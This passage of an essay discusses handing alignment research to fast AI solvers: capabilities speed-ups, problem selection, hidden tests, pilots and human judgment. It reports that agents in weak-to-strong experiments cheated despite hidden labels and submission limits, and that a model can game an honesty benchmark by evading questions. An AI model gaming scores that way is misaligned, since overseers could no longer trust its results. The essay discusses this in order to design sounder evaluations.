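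Agents can also get stuck after they have chosen. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that repeated runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more computing did not close the gaps. Each run seemed to stay within one region of similar solutions. The paper's remedy splits the agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy keeps the files but starts with an empty conversation, and after a while the best-scoring copy continues. On 13 long tasks, this raised the average score by 44% compared with spending the same computing on separate runs and keeping the best. Because the method needs a score to pick the best copy, it helps agents find methods for a fixed problem but does not help them choose the problem.

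### Capabilities research may speed up more

A company can use the same solver for capabilities research and safety research, but capabilities research has more of the clear scores that solvers need. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that a better science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it let people solve alignment. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research.

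This means that a solver could speed up alignment research and still leave the world less prepared. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Work left before AI is dangerous, or before people can align it | 10 years | 8 years |
| Share of time spent solving | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Speed-up if solving gets ten times faster | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Time needed with the solver | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |

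The solver makes alignment research almost twice as fast, but alignment is then ready about 1.6 years too late instead of two years early. To finish in time, alignment research would need a speed-up at least 80% as large as that of capabilities research, because it has 80% as much work left.

One reply is that capabilities research will run short of computing power. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a case in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. They thought computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times the labour. If this bottleneck limited the speed-up of capabilities research in the example to a factor of two, that research would take five years, and alignment would be ready about seven months early. But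 alignment experiments on large models also need computing power, and companies may give them less of it.

Faster capabilities research also gives alignment researchers stronger models to study. The commenter who expected a 5- to 10-fold speed-up thinks ordinary safety research is more useful with access to powerful AIs. In the example, that access would have to cut the remaining alignment work from eight years to about five for the work to finish in time.

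Others doubt that an AI with poor judgment could speed up capabilities so much. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski worries about "slop", meaning AI output that looks convincing but is wrong. A commenter asked why an AI that produces slop about safety would not produce equally useless ideas for improving itself. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether such an idea has the immediate effect they want, and discard it if it doesn't. Its long-term effects are harder to test, so the dangerous ideas are the ones that seem to work at first.

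Demski therefore thinks that the important difference is between short-term and long-term effects, rather than between capabilities and alignment. This fits the experiments with automated alignment researchers, which went well on failures that agents could measure within an hour. It suggests that alignment research could gain more from solvers if people posed more of it as checkable problems. In the example, raising the share of solving in alignment research from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the research time to 2.2 years, well before the danger. That only helps if the new problems are good ones, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to pose them.

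### Which problems to hand over

Carlsmith's advice in *Can we safely automate alignment research* is to begin with research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, then use a great deal of it to help automate the rest safely. But people could easily evaluate defences against tiny pixel changes, so this cannot be the only requirement. Before handing over a problem, a team could ask:

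- Which decision would a good answer change, and who would make it?
- Can people check an answer in much less time than it takes to find one?
- Could a useless answer get an excellent score?
- If the answer is wrong and nobody notices, how much harm could it do?
- Would the answer help capabilities research more than alignment?

The question about useless answers is the easiest to test, because the team can try to invent such an answer or ask an AI to. With the MASK benchmark, the team would soon find that a model can get a perfect honesty score by evading every question, and could add a test of helpfulness before any agent starts work.

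Retraining a small model without the datasets suspected of causing sycophancy would meet the criteria on this list fairly well. Developers would learn which data to change, others could repeat the experiment, and a mistake would do little harm. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release would not meet them, since people can't check the answer quickly and an unnoticed mistake could be disastrous. Eliciting latent knowledge as a whole would not meet them either, but a team could give the AI a precise conjecture about it, as long as people judge what a proof would mean for real models.

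### Scores that agents cannot work towards

Chen and colleagues found that agents' methods carried over much better when the agents worked on several benchmarks at once. Even several scores are not enough if agents can learn to exploit them.

Hiding the answers does not prevent cheating. Anthropic hid the labels in the weak-to-strong experiments, but some agents still found ways to cheat. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, they used their submissions more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

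It is safer to keep a whole test hidden, so that agents never receive a score from it. People then have to be careful how they use it themselves. If they use it once, to check the winning method, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If they use it to choose among ten equally good finalists, the winner's score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of measurement error too high, and they would need another hidden test to get an unbiased score.

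The hidden test should also resemble real use more closely than the benchmarks do. An agent's method for weak-to-strong supervision worked on small models but produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, and a test on another small model might not have revealed this.

### A small test before a large project

With a fast solver, a team can quickly pilot a small version of a project before committing to the full one. Suppose that one problem in five is worth solving and that a full project takes 4.6 weeks with the solver. Without pilots, the team spends an average of 23 weeks for each worthwhile result. If it first runs a half-week pilot on each problem, and then continues with 80% of the worthwhile problems and 30% of the others, the average falls to 14.6 weeks.

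Pilots can also waste time. If a pilot lets through half of the worthwhile problems and half of the others, it doesn't help tell them apart, and the average rises to 28 weeks. This could easily happen, because a small experiment usually shows whether a method works rather than whether the problem matters. Kanke's agents ran hundreds of small experiments, and passing was a poor guide to an experiment's value.

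A pilot is more informative if it tests the reason for choosing the problem. The reason for studying tiny pixel changes was security, so a useful pilot would have used the kind of cruder attack that Gilmer and colleagues tried years later. Similarly, a team that wants to reduce sycophancy could train a model on its chosen benchmark for a day, then have users talk to it. If users find the model as flattering as before, the team has lost a day instead of months.

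Pilots are most useful for long projects. If the solver can finish the whole project in a day, the team may as well attempt several problems and judge them afterwards.

### Letting AI draft the question

An AI that is bad at choosing a precise version of a worry may still be useful for writing many versions. For example, it could write twenty definitions of flattery for people to choose from. But people may struggle to choose if all twenty sound reasonable.

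People often judge a concrete case more easily than a definition, so the AI could look for replies on which its definitions of flattery disagree. Suppose a user shares a hopeless business plan, and the chatbot praises their courage before explaining that the figures don't add up. A definition based on protecting the user's self-image might count this as flattery, while one based on abandoning the truth would not. If each case splits the remaining definitions in half and people give consistent answers, five cases are enough to reduce twenty definitions to one.

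Real answers would be less consistent. Experienced researchers often disagreed about proposals in the TASTE study, and they would probably disagree about some of these cases too. Knowing where they disagree would still be useful before anyone spends months lowering a score. *How to do alignment research at scale* suggests having agents debate in the hope of identifying the point that decides a question, and observes that a person can review work more easily when that point is obvious.

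For a mathematical definition, the AI can instead work out the consequences. If a proposed definition of honesty implies that a model which never answers is honest, people can reject the definition without finding the flaw themselves. A strong solver should be good at this, because deriving consequences is a well-posed problem.

None of these methods will reveal something that all twenty definitions leave out, so people should write down a few examples of what worries them before they see the AI's list. If the definitions miss one of the examples, the list is incomplete.

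### Practice for people

Better human judgment may become more valuable as solvers improve. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive model, a person who contributes 1 unit of research and an AI that contributes 10 produce 11, so doubling the person's skill raises the total only to 12. In the multiplicative model, the person's skill determines how much the AI's work is worth, so doubling it raises the total from 10 to 20.

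An AI that can solve problems but not choose them is closer to the multiplicative view, since a poor question can make all its work worthless. The essay therefore suggests that people who want AI to solve a particular problem should do research on it themselves, so they can supervise the AI as a professor supervises a graduate student.

Fast solvers can help people get this practice. A researcher who gets a result every day sees about ten times as many as one who waits two weeks for each and sees about 25 a year. The researcher could write down a forecast before each experiment and compare it with the result. Over a few months, this would show how good the forecasts are and where they tend to go wrong. Researchers who only read an agent's summary may learn much less, especially if the agent has made all the interesting decisions.

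Daily results mostly train researchers' experimental taste. Feedback on the choice of problem takes longer, but a team could get some by recording why it chose each project and what it expected the project to change, then checking a year later whether anyone used the result. It should do the same for a few rejected projects. With a fast solver, it could carry out some of these, picked at random, to test whether its judgment was better than chance.
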